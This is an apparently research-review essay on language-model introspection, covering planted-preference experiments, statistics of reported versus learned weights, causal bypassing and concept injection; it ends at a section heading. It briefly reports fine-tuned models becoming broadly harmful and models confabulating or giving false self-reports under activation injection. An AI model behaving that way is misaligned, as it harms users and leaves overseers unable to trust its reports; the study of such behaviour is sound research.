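Plunkett and colleagues write that the highest correlation observed in people is about 0.80, close to what their models reached after training. The figure comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Adam Morris co-wrote both that paper and the one on the planted-preference experiments.

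In that research, people made 100 choices between homes to rent or between films, each described by nine attributes. They then rated how much they had cared about each attribute and said which direction they preferred. The researchers couldn't plant the weights, so they estimated them from the choices, allowing for people who take shortcuts such as deciding on a single attribute. They first ran a recovery study, in which the fitting routine recovered the weights of simulated choosers almost perfectly.

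The comparison with language models needs some adjustment, because the figure of 0.80 is an average of separate correlations, one for each person. A second study of homes found a higher average, 0.86. Plunkett and colleagues calculated a single correlation across all characters and attributes, and the closest equivalents for people are 0.65 and 0.74 in the two studies of homes and 0.52 in the study of films. Before training on reports, the models did about as well on this measure as people did with films. Afterwards, they did about as well as people did in the homes study with the 0.74 correlation.

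About half of the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report. Excluding these people, the figures for homes fall to 0.44 and 0.58. The language models had no such easy cases, because every character had five random weights. But the people didn't get 50 worked examples with the correct answers, so the fairer comparison is with the models' results of 0.50 and 0.54 from Experiment 1.

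People also had information that the models lacked, because they had just made 100 choices and could remember some of them. To find out how much this could explain, the researchers showed each person's choices to an observer and paid the observer for accurate estimates of that person's weights. The observers' estimates correlated with the fitted weights at about 0.63 on average for homes and 0.32 for films, compared with 0.80 and 0.57 for the people who had made the choices. Observers could therefore estimate the weights fairly well from the choices alone, but people knew something more about their own preferences. The researchers think direct introspection is the likely explanation, though they don't claim to have proved it.

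### Accuracy without a test of introspection

Plunkett and colleagues say they are agnostic about whether their language models introspect, and they list among the work's limitations that "we did not test whether the models are introspecting". They call the questions about weights "introspection prompts" and the second round of fine-tuning "introspection training" only because the prompts tell the model to introspect.

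Their result wouldn't necessarily count as introspection under Binder and colleagues' definition. Under that definition, a model knows a fact about itself by introspection only if a stronger model with access to the same training data would fail to report it. The 50 training choices for Macbeth don't mention his weights, but a stronger model, or a logistic regression, could estimate the weights from those choices without knowing anything about the model trained on them.

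The learned weights also depend on how the training turned out. If a model uses −40 for floor area where the target was −60, the training choices alone don't reveal the difference. A model that reported −40 would show knowledge of its own behaviour beyond what those choices imply. But a model that reported all the target weights, including −60 for floor area, would still score 0.84 or 0.87.

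## What does the correlation between used and reported weights show?

A correlation of about 0.5 shows that the models' reports contain information about the weights behind their choices, but not that the models can report how large those weights are, because a model that reported only whether each weight was positive or negative could reach the same correlation. The learned weights used for grading are also estimates, and neither Plunkett and colleagues nor Atkinson and colleagues report a recovery test of the regression that produced them.

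### From target to report

The target, learned and reported weights form a chain, and each correlation tests a different part of it.

For GPT-4o, the target and learned weights correlated at 0.84. The correlation depends on both the training and the regression, so a value this high means both must have worked fairly well. A low correlation alone would not have shown whether the model had failed to learn the preference or the regression had estimated the weights poorly from its choices.

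The correlation of 0.54 between learned and reported weights tests the model's report, but only against the regression's estimate of the weights the model uses.

Plunkett and colleagues don't give the correlation between target and reported weights, which would help to interpret the other two correlations. If the reports depend only on the weights the model uses, the targets can affect the reports only through those weights, and the correlation between targets and reports should be about 0.84 × 0.54, or 0.45. If the model has instead picked up an imperfect version of the targets and recites it, whatever weights it uses to choose, the reports should match the targets better than they match the weights it uses, with a correlation of about 0.54 / 0.84, or 0.64. Both figures assume that the regression makes no errors. Atkinson and colleagues do track this correlation in some of their experiments,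 but planting worked so well in their main model that the two possibilities are harder to tell apart.

### Directions without sizes

A report can be right about the direction of a weight, its size, or both. Some idealised arithmetic, which comes from neither paper, shows that the correlation depends little on size.

Take weights spread evenly between −1 and 1, and a model that reports +1 for every attribute it likes and −1 for every attribute it dislikes. The average size of a weight is 1/2, and the standard deviation of the weights is 1/√3. The standard deviation of the reports is 1. If every direction is right, the correlation is:

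(1/2) / (1/√3) = 0.87

So reports that get every weight's direction right but contain no information about its size can still have a correlation of 0.87 with the weights used, well above anything Plunkett and colleagues observed. If only a share p of the directions are right, and errors are equally common for large and small weights, the correlation falls to (2p − 1) × 0.87. That is 0.54 when p is 81% and 0.74 when p is 93%.

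The table gives the share of correct directions that would produce GPT-4o's two scores under this assumption and two others.

| What the model reports | Directions right for a score of 0.54 | Directions right for a score of 0.74 |
|---|---|---|
| The same size for every attribute | 81% | 93% |
| Random sizes, unrelated to the true ones | 86% | 99% |
| The exact size of every weight | 77% | 87% |

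A score of 0.54 could therefore come from a model with perfect knowledge of the sizes or from a model with none, and the two would differ by only four percentage points in how often they got the direction right. This trade-off is like those in prospect theory. Using more characters would give a more precise estimate of the score but wouldn't show which model produced it.

Real learned weights won't be spread evenly. If they followed a bell curve, reporting only their directions would give a correlation of at most 0.80, and the model would need to get 84% of the directions right to reach 0.54. The model is also likely to make more mistakes on small weights, where they lower the correlation less. A model that always got the direction right for weights above 61 on the 100-point scale, and guessed for the rest, would reach 0.54 with only 69% of its directions right.

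The improvement after training on correct reports is just as ambiguous. A rise in correct directions from 81% to 93% would be enough to explain it, even if the models learned nothing new about sizes. We would expect such a rise if the training examples mainly taught the models what a negative number means on this scale.

### Errors in the learned weights

The regression estimates the learned weights from 50 choices per character, and another 50 choices would give slightly different estimates. Random errors in the estimates weaken the correlation, so the models' reports may be more accurate than their scores suggest.

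How much more accurate depends on reliability, which is the share of the variation in a set of measurements that reflects real differences instead of random error. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026), a study of how irrelevant text changes language models' answers, gives the standard formula:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) rearranges the formula to estimate what the correlation would be if both measures were free of noise, dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If the learned weights have a reliability of 0.8 and the reports are perfectly reliable, the observed 0.54 implies a true correlation of 0.54 / √0.8, or about 0.60. The 0.74 after training becomes about 0.83.

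A common way to measure reliability is to fit the regression separately to two halves of the choices and correlate the results. Each fit uses only half the data, so researchers adjust the correlation r upwards to 2r / (1 + r). A correlation of 0.67 between halves, for example, gives a reliability of 0.80. *JudgeProfile* (2026) used this method on language models that judge other models' answers. It fitted a logistic regression to each judge's verdicts, much as the planted-preference experiments do with choices, and found reliabilities between 0.911 and 0.986. At those levels, correcting 0.54 for unreliability would raise it only to between 0.54 and 0.57.

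Plunkett and colleagues do not report the reliability of the learned weights, but their other results set a lower limit on it. The targets contain no measurement error, because the experimenters chose them. If the model had adopted the targets perfectly and the regression's errors were random, the correlation between targets and learned weights would equal the square root of the reliability. Imperfect adoption can only lower that correlation, so the observed 0.84 implies a reliability of at least 0.84², or 0.71. GPT-4o's true score therefore lies between 0.54 and 0.64 before training on reports, and between 0.74 and 0.88 afterwards.

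Reliability also affects the test based on the correlation between targets and reports. If reliability were as low as 0.71, the model would be using exactly the target weights. Reporting the weights it uses would then be the same as reciting the targets, and either would give a correlation of 0.64. Researchers would have to measure reliability before drawing any conclusion from that correlation.

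Weights can be reliable and still be wrong. A routine that always halves the true value and adds 0.3 gives the same wrong answer every time, so its reliability is perfect. The penalty that both groups put on large weights can cause a similar problem, because it may distort the weights estimated from each half of the data in much the same way.

The reports contain noise too, since the model may give different weights when the prompt shows different flats. Plunkett and colleagues averaged ten reports per character, and Atkinson and colleagues averaged 24. Averaging removes much of this noise, so the published scores are probably higher than a user would get by asking once.

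### Five weights at a time

Unlike Plunkett and colleagues, who pooled all 500 attributes, Atkinson and colleagues calculated a separate correlation for each character, from five pairs of numbers, and then averaged the results. Correlations from so few numbers vary widely by chance. If the reports had nothing to do with the learned weights, the standard deviation of a correlation based on n attributes would be:

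1 / √(n − 1)

With five attributes, this is 0.5. In an idealised case where both sets of weights follow a bell curve, reports that contained no information about the weights used would still give a correlation of 0.54 or more for about one character in six, and 0.9 or more for about one in fifty.

One character's score can be misleading, as the figures invented for Macbeth earlier show. His learned and reported weights correlate at 0.91, even though the report gets the direction of his weight for the attribute "quiet" wrong. A report that got all five directions right but gave every weight the same size would score lower, at 0.89.

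Averaging over 100 characters solves most of this problem, because the standard deviation of the average falls to 0.05. Atkinson and colleagues compared an early and a late stage in the training of a model with 32 billion network weights, and found that average faithfulness rose from about 0.25 to 0.83, which is too large an increase to be due to chance. In some other experiments they tested only 32 characters to save time, so the standard deviation of the average is 0.09.

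The same problem arises when researchers classify models by one character's score, as Atkinson and colleagues did for a set of small adapters, each trained on a single character. They required a score above 0.9 for the faithful group and below 0.3 for the unfaithful group, and kept 32 pairs. If the adapters' reports were unrelated to their learned weights, the researchers would have needed well over a thousand adapters to get 32 scores above 0.9 by chance. But the cut-offs don't reliably classify individual adapters. If a model's reports correlated with its learned weights at 0.6 in general, it would score below 0.3 on more than a quarter of characters and above 0.9 on about one in seven. Atkinson and colleagues repeated their main comparison between the groups without the cut-offs, using ten randomly chosen pairs, and got a similar result.

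### Did anyone test the regression?

The table compares what the two papers report with what a recovery study would normally include.

| | Plunkett and colleagues | Atkinson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Choices per character | 50 | 16, using the model's probabilities |
| Recovery from simulated choices | Not reported | Not reported |
| Reliability of learned weights | Not reported | Not reported |
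| Target and learned weights | 0.84 and 0.87 | 0.92 in the late-stage model |
| Separate scores for direction and size | Not reported | Not reported |
| Bias or slope of the reports | Not reported | Not reported |

The lack of a recovery study is a little surprising, because Adam Morris co-wrote both the first of these papers and *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, which includes one.

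The check would be easy to run on simulated choices between random pairs of flats. A rough approximation suggests that the regression would recover the weights well. For a chooser who always takes the higher-scoring option, the true and fitted weights should correlate at about 0.98 with 50 choices and about 0.9 with 16. The regression that Atkinson and colleagues used should do somewhat better than 0.9, because the model's probabilities carry more information than its choices alone. If 0.98 is about right for Plunkett and colleagues, correcting for errors in the regression would raise their 0.54 only to 0.55.

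That is a best case, since the simulated chooser follows a weighted sum exactly. A language model might also tend to answer A, for example. Atkinson and colleagues fit their regression without an intercept, the term that would absorb this tendency. With only 16 decisions, flat A might happen to be quieter in most pairs, and the tendency could then appear in the regression as a preference for quiet. Simulating a chooser with this tendency would show how much it matters.

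Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, ran a similar regression with more precautions, though they studied preferences that nobody had planted. Their models chose between two drugs, policies or pieces of software, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes. Freedman and Toni showed each pair in both orders, so that a habit of answering A would cancel out, and included an intercept in the regression. They fitted it to 4,800 answers for each model and topic, and it predicted the models' choices on new problems 80.4% of the time.

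If the regression predicts choices on new problems, the choices follow a pattern it can capture but, as with sloppy models, this is weaker evidence that each weight is right. Freedman and Toni therefore treat the fitted model as a reconstruction, not ground truth. They also changed the options, for example by hiding an attribute or setting it to "medium" for both, to test whether the attributes with the most influence in the regression also had the most influence on the choice. Neither check replaces a recovery study, but unlike a simulation, either could show that a real model doesn't choose by a weighted sum.

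### What a fuller score would include

The most useful addition would be a separate score for how accurately a model reports the size of its weights. A researcher could correlate the learned and reported weights among attributes with positive learned weights, then among those with negative ones. If a model's reports were accurate only about direction, both correlations would be about zero. Plunkett and colleagues plot the learned and reported weights for all 500 attributes but don't give these correlations. Other researchers could calculate them from the released data.

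Correlation also doesn't measure bias or slope. A model could report every weight as 30 points more positive than it is without changing the correlation. Plunkett and colleagues standardised both sets of weights before comparing them, which removes any overall shift or difference in scale. They had some reason to do this, because choices can't reveal the absolute size of a weight. But if a researcher rescaled each character's learned and reported weights so that the largest was 100, plotting one against the other would show whether the models exaggerate weak preferences or lean towards what most people want.

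Errors may also be correlated within a character. If GPT-4o assumes that Macbeth is keen on everything, all five of his reported weights will be too high for the same reason, and his five attributes will provide less evidence than five unrelated ones. The formula Plunkett and colleagues used has no term for the character, so it treats all 500 attributes as independent. In the worst case, where the five errors are perfectly correlated, the interval around 0.54 would run from roughly 0.37 to 0.71 instead of 0.47 to 0.62. Resampling whole characters instead of single attributes would show how wide the interval should be.

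A score based on choices would be easier to interpret than a correlation. *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, a study of how parents choose schools, found that 16% of 2,828 choices would have been different if people had used the weights they reported instead of the weights fitted to their choices. In an idealised calculation for random pairs of flats, reported and fitted weights lead to different choices about 32% of the time if they correlate at 0.54, and about 23% of the time if they correlate at 0.74. Reports with no information would give 50%. So before GPT-4o was trained on correct reports, someone who used its reported weights to predict its choices would be wrong nearly a third of the time.

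Experimenters could also train the model on flats whose attributes vary together, for example a set in which larger flats always have higher ceilings. These examples would determine only the sum of the two weights, and each model would divide that sum in its own way. The experimenters could measure the division by testing the model on flats where floor area and ceiling height were unrelated. If the weights the model reported matched this division, its report would contain information that nobody could work out from the training examples.

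Finally, another model could try to guess the weights. The comparison with untrained models rules out common sense as an explanation for GPT-4o's accuracy, but not knowledge of the training choices. A stronger test would check whether GPT-4o-mini's reports match GPT-4o's learned weights as well as GPT-4o's own reports do. Both models learned from the same 5,000 choices, so the existing data should be enough for this test. If both sets of reports matched equally well, what both models learned from the examples would be enough to explain GPT-4o's accuracy.

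Such comparisons matter even more for preferences that nobody planted, because common sense can also help a model report them. *Worth the Weight* found that GPT-4o described its weights for choosing homes less accurately than people described theirs, while ChatGPT5 and two other newer models did at least as well as people. A model that knows what home buyers usually want could earn part of that score without knowing anything about itself. Freedman and Toni asked models to name the attribute that had mattered most in a choice, and the answer matched the regression 61.0% of the time. They also asked the same models, in a fresh conversation, to rate how decisive each attribute was without making a choice. The highest-rated attribute matched 61.3% of the time, so making the choice gave the models no advantage in explaining it.

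## Does an accurate report come from the process it describes?

Nobody has shown conclusively that accurate reports of planted preferences depend on the preferences themselves. The most direct evidence comes from Atkinson and colleagues, who found that models that report accurately tend to use the same parts of the network for choosing and for reporting. This makes it more likely that choices and reports have a common cause, but their measure can't determine whether they do in any single model.

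### Two routes to the same answer

A report can be true without depending on the thing it describes. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* gives the example of a model that correctly calls itself "a transformer-based language model" only because its developers trained it to. A different kind of network given the same training would have made the same statement, and it would have been false.

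Morris and Plunkett raise this problem for experiments that change a model by training and then ask it about the change. Researchers hope for a causal chain like this:

training → preference → choices and report

Here the preference is whatever in the network makes the model score flats as it does, and both the choices and the report depend on it. In causal bypassing, the training has two separate effects:

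training → preference → choices

training → stored description → report

The stored description might be "Macbeth wants high ceilings". The learned and reported weights can agree in either diagram. But if someone changed only the preference, a report that depends on the preference should change too, while one that depends on a stored description should stay the same.

The two main controls in the planted-preference experiments don't help here, because they block other routes to an accurate report.

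| Possible source of an accurate report | Control that excludes it |
|---|---|
| Common sense about what people want | Random target weights |
| The model's own earlier choices | Separate conversations |
| A description that training stored in the network | Neither |

Training choices carry information about the weights even when those weights are random, so a network that learns from them how to choose could also learn a description of those weights. That description would be stored in the network's own weights, which are the same in every conversation.

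Bozoukov and colleagues found that a very simple change to a network can affect how it describes itself, even when the training examples contain no self-descriptions. Instead of fine-tuning the model, they added one fixed vector to its activations, optimised to make the answers in the training examples more likely. The model then described itself correctly every time in the risk-taking test and in 87% of its answers about insecure code, about as often as after fine-tuning. The vector may make the model more likely both to choose risky options and to use the word "risk", in which case the self-description needn't involve any access to how the model chooses. One fixed vector couldn't hold 500 separate attribute weights, but training could similarly affect both the choices and the descriptions for each character.

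### Learning to choose before learning to report

Atkinson and colleagues repeated the planted-preference experiment on five models from the open Qwen3 family, with 0.6, 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion network weights. They trained rank-8 adapters on every layer, using the choices of 100 characters. Before this training, every model except the smallest reported its preference weights more accurately than chance, and larger models were more accurate. The researchers suspect that common sense guided both the choices and the reports.

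All five models learned to choose well, with correlations of about 0.9 between target and learned weights. Their reports were much worse. Only the 32-billion-parameter model began to recover its initial accuracy, and the 4-billion and 8-billion models ended up with negative faithfulness, meaning they tended to report liking what their choices weighed against. Atkinson and colleagues can't explain this, but it suggests that the training affected the reports, since reports based only on common sense would have had a correlation of about zero with random weights.

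The researchers then tried 15 combinations of training settings on the 32-billion model and kept the one with the best average score for choices and reports. They compared two stages of its training:

| Training step | Target and learned weights | Learned and reported weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | about 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

At 32 examples per step, the model had trained on about 32,000 choices by the earlier stage and 96,000 by the later one, so it was choosing well long before it could describe its choices.

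The researchers picked these settings partly for their effect on the reports, so the 0.83 shows what such training can achieve, not what it usually achieves. Results were also uneven in another model family, Google's Gemma 4, where Atkinson and colleagues sampled 15 configurations across two model sizes. Some runs of the 31-billion-parameter model scored at least 0.9 for choices and 0.8 for reports, but in all other runs with equally good choices, reports scored 0.3 or lower. The delay between better choices and better reports didn't appear in Gemma 4, where either the two improved together or the reports stayed poor.

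### Where the network stores the preference

A network processes each piece of text through its layers in order, so a mechanism in layer 40 can use what layer 30 has computed but not what layer 50 will compute. If training puts Macbeth's preferences in the late layers, the model can still use them to pick flat A or flat B. But the mechanisms that turn information into a description may be in earlier layers, where they can't use those preferences.

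To find out where the preferences were, Atkinson and colleagues removed the adapter from more and more of the 32-billion-parameter model's 64 layers, working up from the first layer and, separately, down from the last. They checked how well the model's choices and reports still matched the target weights. The match changed five or six layers earlier in the step-3,000 model than in the step-1,000 model. The researchers suggest that reports become accurate once the preferences are in early enough layers for the model's existing mechanisms to describe them. They don't know why training moves the preferences.

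Much else could have changed between steps 1,000 and 3,000, so the comparison doesn't prove that location matters. The researchers then controlled the location directly. When they trained all 40 layers of the 14-billion-parameter model, its reports were poor. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, the reports became much more accurate, and the learned weights still correlated with the targets at 0.75 or more. The improvement didn't come just from training fewer layers, because faithfulness was about zero or negative whenever they trained only later layers.

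When the researchers let the 32-billion-parameter model write out its reasoning before answering, its reports became fairly accurate even at the early stages, with no change in training. Location might explain this too, because words a model has written go back in at the first layer, so written reasoning can carry information from late layers to early ones. Another possibility is that the model imagined a few choices and inferred its weights from them. This was a single run, and the researchers don't test either explanation.

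These experiments show that where training stores information affects whether the model can report it. They don't rule out causal bypassing, because a stored description would probably also be easier to report from an early layer.

### Do choosing and reporting use the same parts?

Atkinson and colleagues next compared which parts of the network mattered for each task, using the 32 pairs of single-character adapters mentioned earlier. Both adapters in a pair had the same training data and settings, and both led to good choices. The adapter that produced inaccurate reports was built on the frozen step-1,000 model, and the one that produced accurate reports was built on the frozen step-3,000 model.

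One way to measure how much a component matters is activation patching. A researcher runs the network under two conditions, copies the component's value from one run into the other, and sees how far the output moves. This takes a separate run for every component. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, describes a shortcut that estimates the effects of all the components at once. It uses gradients, which measure how much the output would change if a component's value changed slightly:

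estimated effect = change in the component's value × gradient

If switching on an adapter raises a component's value from 0 to 0.5 and the gradient is 4, the estimated effect on the output is 2. The estimate assumes that the output keeps changing at the same rate, which may not be true for large changes. Nanda therefore recommends the method for generating hypotheses that researchers then test more rigorously.

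Atkinson and colleagues made the estimates more accurate by turning each adapter up in seven steps and averaging the results. They scored every part of the adapter twice, once for choices and once for reports, and compared the two lists of scores using cosine similarity. The similarity is 1 if the same parts matter in the same proportions, as with scores of (3, 1, 0) and (6, 2, 0), and 0 if the lists have nothing in common, as with (3, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 5).

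The average similarity was 0.34 for the adapters with accurate reports and 0.08 for the others, a difference of 0.26 (95% interval 0.16 to 0.36). The difference depends somewhat on the quality of the approximation. It was only 0.06 to 0.10 with three steps or fewer, but it was stable from four steps on. Layer 38 mattered most for reports in both groups. It also mattered most for choices in the accurate group, but layer 49 mattered most for choices in the inaccurate group, as one would expect if the preferences were stored in layers too late for the model to report them.

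The researchers then checked these estimates by intervening on the adapters. They took the matrices that scored highest on one task, switched on only those, and measured how much of the adapter's effect on the other task returned:

share recovered = 1 − (distance with some matrices on) / (distance with none on)

Distance means how much the model's answer probabilities differ from those with the full adapter. If the distance is 2 with no matrices turned on and 0.5 with ten turned on, those ten recover 75% of the effect. Adapters with accurate reports needed an eighth to a twelfth as many matrices as the others to recover the same share. This is stronger evidence than the similarity scores, because the researchers changed the network and observed the result instead of estimating it.

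### What a shared mechanism leaves open

Atkinson and colleagues caution that their measure separates groups of models, not individual ones. Similarity scores varied more among adapters with accurate reports (standard deviation 0.26) than among the others (0.10). If both sets of scores followed bell curves, an accurate adapter would outscore an inaccurate one only about 82% of the time, and about one in six accurate adapters would score below the average inaccurate one. The researchers therefore treat a high score as good evidence that a model's reports are faithful, but a low score as only weak evidence that they aren't.

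An adapter with accurate reports and a low score might be a "correct confabulator", whose reports are right but come from something other than the preference. This is causal bypassing, and some of the 32 accurate adapters may be examples of it.

The comparison is also confounded by training length. Every accurate adapter was built on the step-3,000 model and every inaccurate one on the step-1,000 model, so longer training might have raised the similarity scores for reasons unrelated to the reports. Atkinson and colleagues looked for the same relationship within the step-1,000 model, which reported some characters' preferences much better than others'. Across 100 characters, similarity and faithfulness correlated at only 0.20, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.38. Similarity therefore accounts for about 4% of the variation in faithfulness, which is weak evidence that it tracks the accuracy of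 the reports and not just the amount of training.

Even if a model's choices and its report have a common cause, that cause might not be the process a user wants to know about. Suppose the network stores Macbeth's five weights in one place and uses them both to score flats and to answer questions. The report depends on the stored weights, but not necessarily on the scoring. If a later layer added a bias towards answering A, it would change the choices but not the report. As Singh and colleagues note, the planted-preference experiments test reports about a model's stable traits, not about the computation behind a particular answer.

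### Changing the behaviour to see whether the report follows

The most direct test for causal bypassing is to change only the state the model is supposed to report. The models in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* failed this kind of test after ordinary fine-tuning. While a model processed a text, the experimenters replaced a neuron's activation at one word with a random value, then asked the model for the activation. When the neuron was in a late layer and the word was not near the end of the text, the reports were unrelated to the replacement values. The models seem to have learned to predict the activation from the surrounding text.

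The experimenters then replaced activations during training too, and trained the models to report the replacement values. This removed most of the causal bypassing. It also made reports of natural activations more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of text, which supports Morris and Plunkett's argument that grounded reports should stay more accurate in new situations. But the models couldn't report on neurons or layers that the training hadn't covered. A preference would be much harder to replace than a single activation, because it may be spread across many parts of the network.

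In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's explanations keep up with changes in its behaviour. They trained a Qwen3 model to explain how its answer to a question would change if, for example, they removed a hint. The training explanations described the original model's behaviour. Training also penalised changes in behaviour, but the behaviour still changed a little. Where the old and new behaviour required different explanations, the model's explanation fitted the new behaviour in 79% of cases involving hints, 82% involving moral judgements and 63% involving refusals. A model that had only learned to reproduce its training explanations should have described the old behaviour.

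Guo and colleagues also copied activations from one run of the model to another. The copies that changed the model's answers most tended to change its explanations most, with a correlation of 0.89. Without the penalty on changes in behaviour, the explanations fitted the old behaviour better than the new, and the correlation was only 0.53. This is good evidence that explanations can depend on the current behaviour. But the task is easier than reporting attribute weights, because the model could work out its answer with and without the hint and compare the two.

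Retraining a model is a less precise test. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports that models that became broadly harmful after fine-tuning also described themselves as more harmful. When the researchers trained them to behave well again, their self-descriptions improved too. The earlier self-descriptions therefore weren't permanent, but the new training could have changed a stored description and the behaviour separately, just as the original training could have.

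### Knowing more than an outsider

Some researchers think that a causal link between a state and a report isn't enough to make the report introspective. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, imagine an experimenter who takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up. The person can correctly say whether they have a fever, and their temperature is a cause of the answer, but anyone else could have read the same thermometer. Hunger is different because, as *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) points out, people know they are hungry without having to observe their own behaviour.

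Song and colleagues therefore require privileged access. On their definition, a model introspects only if it learns about its internal states by a process more reliable than any that a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. They tested this on a model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is. Four GPT and Gemini models wrote a sentence and then judged whether their temperature was high or low. When the prompt had asked for a "crazy" sentence, the models nearly always answered "high", whatever the real setting. They were no better at judging their own temperature than at judging another model's from its prompt and sentence, and they did not beat random guessing in either case.

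The planted-preference results look weaker by this standard. Plunkett and colleagues used ten prompts per character to obtain the reported weights. An outsider could instead use ten prompts to collect choices, which would require no more output, since a choice is one letter and a report is five numbers. If the model always followed its weights, a rough calculation suggests that the outsider's estimates would correlate with them at about 0.75. GPT-4o's reports reached 0.54, or 0.74 after training on correct reports. Real choices are noisier than this calculation assumes, but the reports don't show a clear advantage over watching the model choose.

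Privileged access would give people a practical reason to ask a model about itself instead of measuring its behaviour, but it wouldn't rule out causal bypassing. A model could use a stored description to report in one step what an outsider could learn only from many choices, and the report still wouldn't depend on the model's current preference. Conversely, the person with the thermometer gives an answer that does depend on their temperature, but an observer could read the thermometer just as well.

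Tests of privileged access in other tasks have had mixed results. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), researchers trained a Qwen and a Llama model to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behaviour, and trained each on the same kind of data to predict the other's. For each model, the other's predictions of its behaviour were as accurate as its own. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), by contrast, found that a model's own explanations were more useful for predicting its behaviour than explanations from a different model family that had given the same answer.

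*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) also reports that models explain themselves better than other models do, even more capable ones. But models were better at explaining other models that resembled them, and Singh and colleagues think the advantage follows from the architecture, because a model already processes information in its own internal format, while another model has to learn to translate it. They don't think such an advantage is enough for introspection in the strong sense, which would also require the model to represent its internal states as its own. Using internal states isn't sufficient, since a model also does that when it classifies the sentiment of a film review, which nobody calls introspection.

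## Can models report states planted directly in their activations?

Some models can report that an experimenter has altered their activations, but they are much worse at saying what the alteration was. In these experiments, researchers plant a state in a model while it runs, without any fine-tuning that could also store a description of the state.

### Adding a concept to a running model

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic used a method called concept injection on Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. The method starts with a concept vector, a list of numbers that represents a concept. To get the vector for bread, Lindsey gave the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and recorded its activations at one layer just before it answered. Lindsey then did the same with many other words and subtracted their average activations from those for bread. In a toy network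 with three activations, if bread gives (3, 1, 0) and the other words average (1, 1, 1), the vector for bread is (2, 0, −1).

In a new conversation that doesn't mention bread, the experimenter adds a multiple of this vector to the activations at that layer:

new activations = old activations + strength × concept vector

With a strength of 2, activations of (0, 4, 3) become (4, 4, 1), and the later layers use these new values. In the prompt, researchers tell the model that they can inject "thoughts" into its network and will do so on some trials. They then ask whether it detects one and, if so, what it is about.

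As in a recovery study, the experimenter knows the right answer because they chose it. The network weights are the same on every trial, so a stored description can't explain why the model answers "yes" after an injection and "no" without one. But causal bypassing is still possible in another way. A vector for bread makes a model more likely to write "bread" whatever the question is, so correctly naming the injected concept is weak evidence. Morris and Plunkett argued that the yes-or-no answer is better evidence. A vector for capital letters, for example, has nothing to do with the idea of receiving an injection, and they could see no way for it to produce a "yes" except through the altered state.

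After the researcher Derek Shiller objected, they added a note conceding that this might be wrong. Shiller imagined a playwright who stands to win $1,000 by getting the word "aardvark" into a play about brain stimulation. When the scientist in the play asks a patient whether they feel anything, the playwright has the patient say "yes" because this sets up a line about an aardvark. An injected vector might likewise incline a model to mention the concept, and "yes" would be a convenient way to start. Lindsey tested this by inviting the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. The model could then mention the concept without saying "yes", but its detection rate was 18% in 50 trials, about the same as before.

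### What Claude could report

Lindsey injected 50 words, one at a time, and counted a trial as a success only if the model first said it had detected a thought and then correctly named the word. At the layer and strength that worked best, Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models, succeeded on about 20% of trials. The model often failed to notice weaker injections, and very strong ones made it ramble about the concept or produce garbled text. On 100 trials without an injection, none of the models that Anthropic had released claimed to detect one. That result is still consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to about 3%, which is far below 20%.

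Injections didn't make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions that it normally answers "no". It also detected concept vectors more often than random vectors, which it detected on only 9 of 100 trials even at about four times the usual strength.

In another experiment, Claude read a sentence and had to say the first word that came to mind, but Lindsey replaced its answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say "bread", Claude usually said it was an accident. It more often said it had meant to if Lindsey injected the vector for bread into the activations on the earlier sentence. Injecting the vector after the word had no similar effect. Claude's answer therefore depends partly on its earlier activations, which makes the report grounded, even though the injection made it false in this case.

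Lindsey calls a report introspective only if it is accurate and grounded, the model did not work out its state by reading its own output, and the model registered the state internally before putting it into words. Lindsey offers only indirect evidence for the last condition.

### Noticing a change without knowing what it is

Lindsey's main score combines noticing an injection with naming it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, measured the two separately. They injected 821 concepts into two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer, Qwen claimed to detect a thought in 54% of its usable answers and Llama in 32%. Neither model named the right concept more than 14% of the time at any layer. Neither claimed to detect a thought when nothing had been injected, though there were only 30 such trials for Qwen and 50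 for Llama.

The models' wrong guesses tended to be concrete, pleasant, common words, whatever the planted concept was. "Apple" made up 75% of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses and was also Llama's most common wrong guess. A model with partial access to the concept should make near misses, such as "cake" for bread. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that detection is content-agnostic, meaning that the models detect that something unusual has happened but not what it is.

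The vector's continuing effect on the text seems to produce the correct names. When the researchers stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, Qwen claimed to detect an injection about as often as before, but it mentioned the right concept much less often for injections at the middle and later layers. Correct names also came later in the answer, after an average of 15 to 43 words depending on the layer, compared with about 12 for wrong guesses. This supports Morris and Plunkett's suspicion that naming is open to causal bypassing.

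This would count as a failure in a recovery study. A fitting routine that could tell whether a learning rate was zero, but usually returned 0.5 for any other value, would detect the parameter without recovering its value.

Even the detection result needs careful controls. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself, so Lederman and Mahowald concentrated on layers where this happened less. At one of those settings, Qwen still claimed to feel as though it had hands in 29% of its answers, and in 16% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It had shown little of this bias on plain questions with an obvious "no" answer. The researchers consider the effect real because, at the same layers, Qwen still claimed injections more often than it made these false claims.

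### How an injection turns "no" into "yes"

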